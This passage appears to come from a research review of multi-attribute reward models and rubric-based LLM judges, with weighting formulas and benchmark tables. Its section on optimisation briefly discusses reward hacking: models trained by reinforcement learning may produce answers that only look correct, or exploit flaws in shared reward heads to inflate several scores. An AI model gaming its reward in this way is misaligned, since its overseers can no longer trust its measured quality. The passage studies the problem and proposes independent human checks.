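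The correlation in this formula is between the criteria's errors, not their scores. Two criteria can have highly correlated scores because both usually score the better answer higher, but using both would still help if their errors were on different pairs. The 0.94 correlation between helpfulness and correctness grades therefore doesn't by itself prove that one of them is useless for predicting people's choices. Their errors in predicting those choices would also have to overlap.

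Shen and colleagues reduce the weight on redundant criteria by setting $w = \Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the criteria and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Suppose two of three criteria correlate at 0.9 and the third is independent. The weights are then 0.73, 0.73 and 1, so the near duplicates together get 59 per cent of the total instead of 67 per cent. If all three were equally informative, the best share would be 51 per cent, so the method corrects about half of the double counting in this example. It estimates the covariance without data on which answers are right, so it may also reduce the weight on criteria that agree because both are correct.

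The researchers tested these weights on two benchmarks: JudgeBench, with 350 difficult pairs of answers, and PPE, with about 10,200 human preferences. A language model produces their refined rubrics by splitting broad criteria into narrower ones and removing those that are redundant or favour a weaker model's answers. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Method | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
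|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Refined rubric, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| Refined rubric, weights chosen by a language model | 72.4 | 72.6 | 63.5 | 69.7 |
| Refined rubric, weights adjusted for correlation | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Adjusting the weights for correlation added 2.5 to 3.7 points over equal weights, but only about one point over weights chosen by a language model, which is three to five pairs on JudgeBench. The choice of criteria mattered more. Asking for one overall verdict worked much better than using a rubric written from the prompt alone, but worse than using the refined rubrics in every column.

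So several criteria can predict preferences better than one overall judgement. But here a model writes the criteria for each prompt after seeing eight sample answers, and five fixed attributes have neither advantage. The refined rubrics also take far more computation than a single verdict, and using some of that extra computation on the verdict might have improved it too.

### Do the correlations survive optimisation?

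A correlation between two scores is a more reliable guide for choosing among existing answers than for training a language model to write new ones. Suppose helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.94 among a model's answers and follow a joint normal distribution. Answers two standard deviations above average in helpfulness will then average 1.88 standard deviations above the mean in correctness. Training changes the answers themselves, so the correlation may not hold for the new ones.

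In a possible example from the earlier HelpSteer2 experiments, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a Llama 3 70B model on their combined score, which gives correctness the largest weight. The model's helpfulness rating on MT-Bench rose from 7.96 to 8.13, but its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 0.60 to 0.56.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the test's format was the cause. They used a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, and the training prompts contained few multiple-choice questions. Training may therefore have made the model worse at such questions without making its written answers less accurate.

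Their other results partly support this explanation. They also used direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Training on pairs chosen by helpfulness grades raised the TruthfulQA score to 0.632. A further round, on pairs chosen by the same combined score as in reinforcement learning, left it at 0.633, so optimising the combined score doesn't always reduce truthfulness. This round differed from the reinforcement learning in both prompts and algorithm, and either could explain the contrast.

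The correctness head may also be part of the cause. If it gives high scores to answers that only look right, reinforcement learning may produce more of them. A researcher could test this by fact-checking the model's answers before and after training and comparing the change in accuracy with the change in the correctness score.

#### Which attributes moved together

Zhang and colleagues tracked all five HelpSteer2 attributes while training Gemma 2B by reinforcement learning. With an ordinary Bradley-Terry model as the reward, complexity and verbosity rose while helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. With the preference head of their joint model as the reward, all five rose. Helpfulness, correctness and coherence therefore moved in the same direction in both runs, but complexity and verbosity moved with them only in the second.

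These measurements come from the joint model's own attribute heads, which biases them in its favour. Its preference head and attribute heads share a hidden state, so answers that exploit a flaw in one head may also get inflated scores from the others. But two outside checks also favoured the joint reward. A separate reward model trained on human preferences gave higher scores to answers from the language model trained with the joint reward. GPT-4o preferred that language model in 76 per cent of comparisons and the one trained with the ordinary reward in 24 per cent.

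Tsoi and Dönmez's training runs also fit this pattern, since ArmoRM's helpfulness and correctness scores continued to move together while helpfulness and truthfulness diverged. So far, nearly duplicate scores have stayed correlated under optimisation, while weaker correlations have sometimes broken down. But both studies used reward models to measure these attributes, so heads that share errors could make correctness appear to improve with helpfulness when it doesn't.

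#### Training against one score and against five

NVIDIA's researchers also trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct twice with the same reinforcement learning method, once against their best single-score reward model and once against the older five-attribute model. The win rates in the table are from Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user questions.

| Reward used in training | Average answer length, characters | Arena Hard win rate |
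|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1,729 | 55.7 |
| Five attributes | 1,506 | 49.3 |
| Single score | 1,843 | 58.6 |

The five-attribute reward led to shorter answers and worse results on difficult questions, while the single score led to longer answers and better results. Having five attributes may not have caused the worse results, because the two reward models also differed in other ways. The single-score model was built on a newer language model and was more accurate on RewardBench, at 94.1 against 88.8 per cent. It was also used for two rounds of training, while the five-attribute model was used for only one because a second round didn't help.

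A fair test would train two language models, one against the reward model that learned only helpfulness and the other against the one that learned all five attributes. These reward models differed only in their training grades and have almost equal RewardBench scores, so a difference in the language models' answers would be easier to attribute to the extra attributes. People who had graded none of the training data could then rate several answers per prompt on each attribute. Their ratings would show whether the correlations between attributes had changed, without relying on the reward models' own scores.
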